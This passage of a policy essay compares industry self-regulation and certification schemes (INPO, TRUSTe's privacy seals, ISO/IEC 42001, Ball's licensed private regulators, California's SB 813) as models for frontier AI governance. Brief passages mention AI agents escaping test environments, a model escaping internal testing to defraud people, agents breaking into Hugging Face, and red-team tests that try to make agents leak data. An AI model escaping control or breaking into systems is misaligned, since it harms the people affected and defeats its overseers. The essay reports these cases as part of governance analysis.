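The Oil Spill Commission treats Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's power, and says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown. But in his own chronology, Pate attributes the order to reports of operators sleeping, and he says elsewhere in the letter that these reports came from the General Electric engineers. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept its licence to run for more than a year after its first 5. INPO's practice may have changed later.

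In the two years when INPO could only persuade, the company produced improvement plans and its grade rose slightly. Its top executives left after the NRC closed the plant. But the NRC's milder measures hadn't worked either. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it blamed partly on complacency, and that November the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

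The shutdown made the problem too expensive to ignore, and INPO then persuaded the board that the company's own executives were the cause. The NRC, unlike INPO, had the power to close the plant, but it might have struggled to convince the board that the company's whole culture was at fault. The directors could hardly dismiss that judgement when it came from the rest of their industry.

### The safety record

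Nuclear plants have become much more reliable and safer for workers since INPO began. In 1980 the median reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, and by 2006 it had none. Over the same period, the industrial accident rate fell from 2.1 to 0.22 injuries per 200,000 hours worked. The typical plant's capacity factor, its output as a share of the maximum possible, rose from 63% to about 90%.

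These figures come from INPO, which writes that it does "not take credit for this success". That is sensible, because other factors could also explain it. Government oversight continued throughout, operators gained experience, and utilities replaced ageing equipment such as steam generators. Utilities also had good reason to prevent shutdowns, because they earn more when their reactors run without interruption. Since every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way they did for Responsible Care.

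The absence of another meltdown suggests that reactors became safer, but it doesn't show how much of this was due to INPO. According to Wallace, American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years without a major accident before Three Mile Island. The country's 104 reactors later accumulated that many in less than four years. If the old rate had continued, there should have been several more meltdowns by 2010, although one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

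Inspections every two years also didn't prevent serious lapses. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly degraded reactor vessel head, and INPO blamed the damage partly on a weak safety culture, which its inspections were supposed to detect. Ellis himself describes self-regulation as imperfect and insufficient.

### Candour at the public's expense

Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders, and they avoid using them in lawsuits. When an inspection produces a useful lesson, INPO shares it on a private website without naming the plant. NEIL can read the reports at INPO's office. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read them too. It must also make sure that the NRC learns of any defect the law requires a utility to report.

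The argument for secrecy is that people will talk more openly about their mistakes if what they say can't end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. Members do share a lot with one another, sending INPO more than 2,000 reports a year on problems at their plants. When one plant found scoring on a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, others were able to inspect their own generators before they failed.

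But people living near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not have learned from INPO that it had given the plant its lowest grade. Even in September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release files on the plant, and the company appealed. INPO's best-known success also depended on an exception to its usual confidentiality. TMI-Alert dates Austin's resignation to just after Pate's criticisms were published.

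INPO therefore provides quite strong accountability within the industry but gives outsiders very little evidence. This is easier to accept because the NRC also inspects plants itself. Without a public regulator, residents would have to trust that the industry's private grades were honest.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, study nuclear power and aviation and argue that industry-led schemes can be important in making frontier AI safer. Ellis is more doubtful about copying INPO. He says the medical, refining and oil industries all explored the idea but lacked several features of nuclear power. Frontier AI has only some of these features.

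INPO had so few members that all their chief executives could fit in one room. Advanced AI also involves few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international governance can focus on 5 to 10 of them. But a small group can leave out the company that matters most. Lawfare notes that every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The nuclear industry itself may become less close-knit. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that most of the dozens of organisations exploring new reactors have never built one, and that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape.

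Competition is a much bigger obstacle. Utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets from one another. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would see methods that her employer would want. Inspectors from outside the competing companies could reduce this problem, but they would probably have less recent experience of the work. A foreign utility also could not take over Pennsylvania's customers while Peach Bottom was closed. But American AI companies have foreign competitors, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an administration reluctant to regulate them heavily for fear of losing ground to China.

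Shared insurance would also be hard for AI developers to reproduce. NEIL could spread the cost of an accident over about 100 reactors and compare their records when setting premiums. An insurer owned by 5 to 10 developers would have far fewer records to compare, and a single catastrophe could bankrupt it.

INPO also had a regulator behind it, the NRC, that could close a plant. The two still work together, most recently on *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC published in May 2026 under an international safety convention. Lawfare points out that the Frontier Model Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. But the American government has shown that it can block a model. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, says the government regularly prevents releases, but on "unspecified criteria". That gives an industry inspector weaker support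 than the NRC gave INPO, because the inspector can't easily warn a company that its model may be blocked if neither of them knows the criteria.

The utilities could also agree on what good operation looked like. They could count automatic shutdowns, radiation doses and injuries, and experienced operators could recognise a badly run control room. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that AI has no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even how much a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It criticises a proposed federal framework for leaving these methods to be developed later by the government's AI testing centre and the companies it will measure. This arrangement isn't necessarily a mistake, since INPO's criteria also came partly from the companies it inspected, and that worked because INPO had the final say.

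Safety standards can weaken when the body that writes them also lobbies for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute did both for oil companies, and industry officials told the Oil Spill Commission that the institute's standards had become easy for almost any operator to meet. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power because it believes lobbying would damage its credibility.

AI developers could copy INPO's system for sharing failure reports more easily than its grading system. A company can describe how its agents escaped from a test environment, and how it fixed the flaw, before anyone has agreed on how to score its safety from 1 to 5.

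## Web privacy seals and the problem of who applies

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so membership doesn't distinguish careful utilities from careless ones. Privacy seals for websites were optional. A site could pay to display one, hoping to gain visitors' trust. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which began certifying sites in 1997. The economist Benjamin Edelman later found that popular sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

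### What the seal required

In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a law on children's data but preferred industry self-regulation for adults' data. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, by FTC staff members Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999), called seal programmes an encouraging development. The business consortium CommerceNet and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, had founded one such programme, TRUSTe, as a non-profit. By mid-1999 it had more than 500 members.

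A site that wanted the seal had to post a privacy policy stating what personal information it collected and how it used that information. It also had to give visitors some choice over how their information was used, keep the information secure, and let TRUSTe help settle complaints. TRUSTe reviewed the policy and a self-assessment questionnaire the site filled out. Later, TRUSTe could track marked entries in the site's customer database to check whether the site removed people who asked to be taken off. If it suspected a breach, it could send in an auditing firm.

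TRUSTe charged companies for the privacy seal on their sites, from $599 for a small company with one brand to $75,000 for a large one with up to 300 brands, according to *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?*

TRUSTe's seal covered less than a visitor might assume. The consultancy Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) describes complaints that TRUSTe rejected as outside its scope. In AOL's case, TRUSTe said the seal applied to www.aol.com but not to members.aol.com.

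Yet TRUSTe promoted the seal to consumers as "The Mark of a Trustworthy Company", a slogan that was still on its website in 2007 (TRUSTe, 2007). Many people seem to have taken it that way. The Los Angeles Times (2000) cited a survey in which 69% of web users recognised the symbol and 55% said it increased their trust in a site. When researchers later showed several seals to 143 students, 42% recognised TRUSTe's, but 15% also said they recognised a fake one made from clip art. The students generally knew that seals were supposed to build trust, but were much less sure what a site had to do to get one.

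### Edelman's comparison

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites. To identify the bad ones, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address into each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware, software that secretly monitors the user. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to bad sites.

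| Popular sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Nearly 95% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, but a visitor who used the seal to choose between two popular sites would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it.

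An online shop can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of plain text, and it may be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members were still significantly worse. The gap also remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of the 28 sites it listed in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites it listed in January 2006. (The 3.4% figure is lower than the 5.4% figure apparently because it covers the whole list, not only the popular sites.) Edelman had no tests from the 1990s, so he had to assume that sites later found to be untrustworthy had always been so.

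BBBOnline, which belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus, was stricter than TRUSTe. Applicants had to be members of their local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only three of the sites it certified were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if they had been no better than average. That difference could be luck, and none of Edelman's estimates for this seal is statistically significant. BBBOnline seems to have avoided TRUSTe's problem, but it is less certain that the sites it certified were better than others.

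BBBOnline's strictness also made it slow. It had a backlog of applications and reported issuing only 631 certificates. By the time Edelman's paper came out, it had closed the privacy seal to new applicants. In his comparison, the two certifiers' top annual fees were similar, about $7,000 and $8,000, so price probably doesn't explain why TRUSTe attracted more sites.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every site that did first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy.

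That objection is partly right. SiteAdvisor tested for problems such as spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's website rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. A site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore weak evidence that members broke TRUSTe's rules, but much stronger evidence that the rules fell short of what the slogan implied. Edelman also cites a study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. The problem may well have extended to privacy itself.

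Edelman disclosed that he was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a for-profit company that stood to benefit if people came to trust its tests more than a seal. But SiteAdvisor tested sites with and without seals in the same way, so his tie to the company is more a reason to question his choice of measure than his count.

TRUSTe also disputed some of Edelman's examples. He had named four bad sites, including Maxmoolah, which promised free gifts. Giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah and one other site had left the programme, and that it had listed a third, FunWebProducts, by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that Maxmoolah had held the seal for more than a year, and that TRUSTe's list also included six sites nearly identical to FunWebProducts.

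Those listing errors could have inflated his result a little. If all seven sites were among the 50 untrustworthy ones, removing them would have lowered the rate from 5.4% to 4.7%, which is still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

### Adverse selection in numbers

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known, honest shop can manage without a seal, but a site that plans to spam people needs a way to get their email addresses. Adverse selection may also help explain why heavier polluters joined Responsible Care.

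Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 firms are bad. Of the bad firms, 60% apply for a seal, compared with 30% of the good ones, so the certifier gets 60 bad applicants and 270 good ones. All the good applicants pass. The quality of the seal then depends on how many of the bad applicants the certifier catches:

| Bad applicants caught | Bad firms certified | Good firms certified | Bad share of certified firms |
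|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 270 | 15.1% |
| 50% | 30 | 270 | 10.0% |
| 80% | 12 | 270 | 4.3% |

Ten percent of all firms are bad. If the certifier catches only 20% of bad applicants, a customer should trust a certified firm less than a firm picked at random, even though the certifier rejected some bad applicants.

The seal is good news only if a bad firm is less likely than a good firm to end up with one. If the certifier catches a share *c* of the bad applicants, 60% × (1 − *c*) of all bad firms get the seal, compared with 30% of all good firms. The condition is therefore

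60% × (1 − *c*) < 30%, or *c* > 1 − 30/60 = 50%.

Edelman derives the general form of this condition from Bayes' theorem. TRUSTe's seal did not meet it. In his data, about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones.

The threshold depends on how much more likely bad firms are to apply than good ones, not on the share of bad firms in the population. If 90% of bad firms applied instead of 60%, the certifier would have to catch more than two thirds of the bad applicants. As visitors come to trust a seal more, it becomes more valuable to dishonest sites, so more of them may apply, and the seal can become less reliable even if the check stays the same.

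TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate doesn't show whether its check was good enough. In the example, 18% of applicants are bad. If the certifier rejected 12% of all applicants and every rejected firm was bad, it would catch about two thirds of the bad ones. But if it rejected 12% at random, 18% of certified firms would still be bad.

Edelman doubted that TRUSTe was catching many untrustworthy sites. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. He reports that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change or order an on-site audit. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and that it had publicly expelled a company called Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued it. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it. The attorney general's case later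 revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can last a long time if visitors are slow to learn to ignore it, because sites have a reason to pay for it until they do. TRUSTe's first members included trustworthy companies, and less reputable sites could benefit for years from the good impression those companies had made.

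### When the careful apply

Selection can also work the other way, with good firms more likely to apply. If the rules require things a careful firm already does, such as keeping proper records, passing takes it almost no extra work. A careless firm would have to reorganise, so it usually doesn't apply. If 60% of 900 good firms and 20% of 100 bad ones apply, the certifier gets 540 good applicants and 20 bad ones. Even if it approves them all without checking, only 3.6% of certified firms are bad, compared with 18% of the rest.

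This certificate is quite informative, but there are still 100 bad firms, and none of the 1,000 has changed how it works. A study comparing certified firms with uncertified ones would make the scheme look very successful. The scheme could do some good indirectly if customers moved to the certified firms and the others improved to win them back. BBBOnline may have worked partly by attracting companies that were already good, because a company with few complaints would have found it easy to join, but Edelman's data can't show whether its members changed anything.

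A scheme that attracts worse applicants can still improve their conduct. If TRUSTe really did make every member change something before certifying it, some of those sites probably became a little better, even though members were still worse on average than sites that never applied.

### The FTC's action against TRUSTe

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. Its published rules required members to renew their certification every year. In its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to conduct annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe kept certifying customers whose privacy policies still called TRUSTe a non-profit, in some cases until autumn 2013.

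TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014, without admitting or denying the charges. It told The New York Times that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved customers with multiyear contracts (*FTC Penalizes TRUSTe*, 2014). Most of these customers had signed for two years, and TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year. This makes the lapse look less serious, but visitors could not tell which sites had missed a review.

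The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in March 2015, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and, for ten years, to send the FTC sworn reports on how it assessed members of its children's privacy programme. That programme had legal weight because the FTC could let TRUSTe discipline members instead of investigating them itself. The order runs until at least 2035, and the FTC said that each violation could bring a penalty of up to $16,000.

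Consumer groups called the payment "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that it reflected a significant portion of what customers had paid TRUSTe for the reviews it skipped. The payment was less than $200 per missed review and about 4% of TRUSTe's annual revenue, which Galexia reported as $5 million in 2008. The consumer groups seem to be right about deterrence, because a certifier that only has to give back part of the money when caught still profits from skipping reviews unless it also loses customers.

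Edelman's main criticism was that TRUSTe certified untrustworthy sites, but the FTC did not accuse it of that. The FTC's case was fairly simple because TRUSTe had made a specific promise to review sites every year. It would have been much harder to prove that a process TRUSTe called "rigorous" was not. The order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it checks sites, or how often, but sets no general minimum for the checks. Outside the children's programme, TRUSTe could comply by reviewing sites less often and saying so.

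In April 2017 TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general, who alleged that it had not properly checked children's websites for tracking software (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement*, 2017). That July the FTC approved changes to the children's programme and still left TRUSTe officially in charge of it (*Application of TRUSTe for Approval of Modifications*, 2017).

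## Certificates for AI developers

An AI developer's certificate usually concerns something outsiders can't see, such as how the company assesses risks before it releases a model, whereas visitors to a site with TRUSTe's seal could read the privacy policy behind it. The best-known certificate for AI developers is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and covers how a company manages its AI work. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed a more valuable kind, which would protect a developer when people sue over harm done with its models. A California bill of 2025 would have created that protection, but legislators removed almost all of it before the governor signed the bill in September 2026.

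### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The auditor looks for evidence that:

- senior managers have adopted an AI policy and made particular people responsible for it
- the company assesses the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on individuals and society
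- it has chosen controls to deal with those risks, and can justify leaving out any of the 38 that the standard lists
- it audits itself and corrects the problems it finds

The first audit has two stages. The auditor reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

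A company chooses which parts of its business to put forward for certification, so a certificate is hard to interpret without its scope. Amazon's cloud division announced its first accredited certificate in November 2024. It covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers; Q Business, an office assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Someone who read only that Amazon was "ISO 42001 certified" might have assumed that the certificate covered all of Amazon's AI. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025, issued by the accredited certifier Schellman.

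A certifier also has to know enough about AI to ask good questions. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general rules for firms that certify management systems. It covers what the audit team has to know and how much time the certifier must allow for the audit. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against these rules.

### How a certified company can release an unsafe model

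Suppose a certified company tests a new model and finds that it gives real help in 10% of attempts to plan a biological attack. The company's own risk criteria allow any rate below 15%. The responsible manager signs the assessment, the staff file it correctly and the company releases the model.

An auditor who arrives six months later might find nothing wrong. The company assessed the risk, applied its criteria, recorded the decision and gave the job to a named person. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for help with biological attacks, or for anything else a model can do, so a 10% result doesn't breach it. The auditor might question how the company chose 15%, but the company only has to show that it followed a reasoned process. Responsible Care's certificates had the same weakness.

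In a 2021 review of AI certification, Cihon and colleagues advised schemes to emphasise lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and to adjust technical criteria as the technology changes. A limit on a particular test score might be obsolete within a year. They also found that the schemes of the time neglected the management of processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled. However, the criteria that last longest also tend to be the least directly related to what a model does.

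### What the environmental standard suggests

ISO 14001 works in much the same way and has a longer record. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American plants that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, Potoski and Prakash found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others. In another study that year, of about 3,700 plants, they found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. They tried to account for plants choosing whether to apply.

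This is encouraging, because ISO 14001 doesn't set emission limits either. A systematic review by Boiral and colleagues (2018) also found mostly favourable results across the wider literature, although many of the studies relied on self-reports from managers at certified companies.

It would be risky to expect as much from ISO/IEC 42001. The plants in the 2005 studies were all subject to the Clean Air Act, so they had legal limits to meet and inspectors to satisfy, whereas AI developers mostly set their own targets, however good their procedures are. There is also no AI equivalent of the emissions data used in those studies, so nobody has yet shown that certified developers release safer models.

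Some newer schemes also test the product. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, certifies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as handling refunds, with little supervision. Testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking a customer's data, and repeat the tests at least every quarter. The company also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to want accurate tests, because insurers lose money when a badly tested agent fails. Passing such tests is much better evidence about a particular agent than a management certificate, though it depends on whether the testers thought of the right attacks.

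### Certification in return for legal protection

A developer gets little from a demanding certificate if its customers don't care about it. Several proposals would therefore have the law reward certified developers.

In an early proposal, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer called for a government agency that would certify AI systems as safe. People harmed by a certified system could win damages only by proving negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Certification would be voluntary, but the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, so they would have to pay damages however careful they had been.

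*Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (Worley, 2018) proposed a self-regulatory body for projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans at every task. The body would certify safety work, inspect its members and penalise those that secretly raced ahead, but the proposal offered no legal protection.

Worley estimated how large the penalties would have to be. In his example, two companies each spend $1 trillion to build AGI, and the market is worth $4 trillion. If one company races and the other cooperates, the first makes a profit of $3 trillion and the second loses $1 trillion. If both race or both cooperate, each makes $1 trillion. Racing therefore leaves a company $2 trillion better off whatever its rival does, so the penalty has to be larger than that.

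A company that has just spent $1 trillion is unlikely to have another $2 trillion to forfeit. Worley accepted that the body would need to combine several sanctions, including forced shutdowns, and that some would require help from governments. Under his numbers, two companies that both race make $1 trillion each, the same as they would make by cooperating, and the danger falls on everyone else. The companies therefore have no financial reason to set up the body, a problem Worley doesn't discuss.

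He also warned that the body might shut out qualified researchers, or make it look as if more was being done about safety than really was. His first example of a working self-regulatory body was TRUSTe, which he credited with limiting online privacy regulation by governments outside the EU. By then TRUSTe had settled with the FTC over its missed reviews. Treating the absence of regulation as a measure of success would suit the industry better than the public.

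### Licensed private regulators

The most detailed recent proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), combines Scherer's legal incentive with private certifiers. A government commission would license several private regulators. Each regulator would write its own safety and security standards, certify developers that chose to join, and audit them once a year. The commission would periodically audit the regulators and decide whether to renew their licences.

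In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour, which is legal protection for those who meet a stated standard. Victims could not sue the developer for injuries or losses caused by other people's misuse of its models. If a criminal used one of these models to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer.

A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would also not cover breaches of civil rights or consumer protection statutes, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes during internal testing and starts defrauding people. OpenAI would still have been exposed to claims over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because it was running them itself.

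Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks no developer could afford to answer for everything people do with machine intelligence. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. The industries he mentions are among the most heavily regulated in America, which weakens the comparison, as he partly concedes. Under his plan, a developer could trade its liability for oversight by a private body of its choice.

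Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way to compensate people. He reports that roughly half the money courts award reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people who can't sue, and his outline includes no such fund. The victim of the bank fraud would get nothing from the developer.

The safe harbour could also attract careless developers more than careful ones. Suppose certification costs $30 million a year. A careful developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in claims over misuse would lose $10 million by joining, while a careless one that expects to pay $300 million would gain $270 million. Web privacy seals suffered from the same adverse selection, but the reward for passing the check would be much larger here. Ball's exception for gross negligence would help only if a court later found that the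 company's carelessness met that standard.

Ball suggests weaker versions for legislators who find a full safe harbour too generous. The protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, a certified developer might get only a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes it took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. He expects that some companies would not join if they got only a presumption.

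### Whether competing certifiers lower their standards

Ball wants several regulators so that they compete. He hopes this will hold down costs and let them experiment with new methods, including AI that monitors AI. Some could specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download. With no rivals, Scherer's single agency would have had less reason to improve.

But developers would choose their regulator, and many would presumably prefer an undemanding one. A regulator that fails too many applicants could lose them to a competitor.

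Ball's safeguard is to make a lax regulator risky for all its customers. If a certified developer causes serious harm and the commission finds that its regulator was negligent, the regulator loses its licence. All the other developers it certified then lose their legal protection, even if they did nothing wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A lenient regulator saves each developer $20 million a year, and losing the safe harbour would cost $500 million. Each developer has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that ends the regulator's licence. With *n* developers under the same regulator, the expected loss for each is

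$500 million × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

| Developers under the lenient regulator | Chance it loses its licence in a year | Expected loss for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $10 million |
| 2 | 4.0% | $20 million (just under) |
| 3 | 5.9% | $29 million |
| 5 | 9.6% | $48 million |

In this example, one or two developers would still find the most lenient regulator worth using, but a third developer would do better with another. The safeguard therefore stops the whole industry from choosing the most lenient regulator without putting it out of business.

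Its success depends on whether the commission is willing to revoke a regulator's licence. If that regulator had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose much of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission would face great pressure to find a milder remedy. The threat would therefore be weakest where the most damage had been done. It would also be much weaker if developers could switch regulators quickly, since a company that could get a new certificate within a month might lose only a small part of that $500 million.

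### How California's bill lost its shield

California came close to trying something like this with SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The organisation Fathom sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, though he wrote that the views in it were his own.

The March 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have designated these bodies (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, legislators had reduced the immunity to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

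According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill at that stage would have required anyone applying to be a certifier to have a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. Certifiers would have had to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer met their requirements, and the attorney general would have approved certifiers for three years at a time. The presumption would have applied only if the system had a certificate at the time of the injury.

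Later amendments removed the presumption. In June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two kinds of standard. The lower standard would test whether a system met legal requirements, and the higher standard would test whether it went substantially beyond them. Auditors with proven expertise could become "independent verification organisations" and apply the higher standard.

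Business groups criticized the commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the state's Chamber of Commerce, which doubted that seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that developers would face conflicting rules from state to state. Later amendments removed the commission and both kinds of standard.

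The versions differ most in what a developer could get from them in court:

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the certifiers or verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Civil immunity for harm from a certified system |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | None |
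| September 2026 (final) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

### What a verified developer gets

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a verified developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Assembly committee added that clause in its July amendments.

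In the bank fraud case, the immunity of March 2025 would probably have ended the victim's lawsuit against the developer. Under the May version, the victim could have continued but would have had to overcome the assumption that the developer had been careful. Under the final law, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it. A court might well have admitted such evidence without the new law. The audit could also help the victim if it identified a weakness that the developer then ignored.

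The clause refers to any audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", whether or not a state-approved verifier performed it. It is unclear which standards will qualify, because the final law mostly directs the agency to consider existing standards when deciding who may be a verifier. It no longer directs anyone to write standards for AI systems themselves, so courts may have to decide what the clause covers.

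Developers do not have to hire a verifier before releasing a system in California, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and the first of its kind in the nation.

Few frontier developers seem likely to volunteer for so small a reward, though some may want a verifier's report for business customers or insurers. But a careless developer would also have much less reason to shop for a lenient verifier than under Ball's plan, because the certificate won't protect it from lawsuits.

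Legislators elsewhere have tried to make outside checks mandatory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a bill passed by the Illinois legislature in 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. A discussion draft in Congress would require licensed verification organisations to check such developers twice a year. Either approach would apply whether or not a developer wanted to join, though the quality of the auditors would matter even more than in a voluntary scheme.

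### Who approves the verifiers

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers and its procedures for suspending them. An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff and can stay independent. It can revoke a verifier's designation for reasons such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

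A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. That rules out a fee like TRUSTe's, payable only on approval, but the verifier may still want the company to hire it again next year. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 include the more thorough remedy of pooled or government funding for evaluators, so that none relies on a particular developer for its income.

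The companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. Registration is much easier to obtain than designation as a verifier. The auditor pays a fee and supplies information about its services, credentials and methods, and the text does not require anyone to check its competence first. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove it from the register or refer it to the attorney general.

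To keep auditors independent, the law bars them from examining work that they designed or carried out for the client. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a major role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. For example, an engineer who had a major role in a developer's safety tests until March could not audit those tests that December. Accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

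Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars people working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client only until their part in it is over, so they could start there the following week. An auditor who hopes to work for a well-paying AI developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. The registry was also postponed from 2027 to 2029.

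The law also defines a covered audit narrowly, as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines similar things. A voluntary test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may fall outside the definition, in which case the registration and independence rules would not apply to the tester.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the client a signed report that covers the findings, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including evidence the auditor could not get. Verifiers under SB 813 must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding. The public will therefore learn quite a lot about who checks AI developers and how, but neither law requires anyone to publish what the checks found.

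## The Bangladesh Accord: a pledge with arbitration

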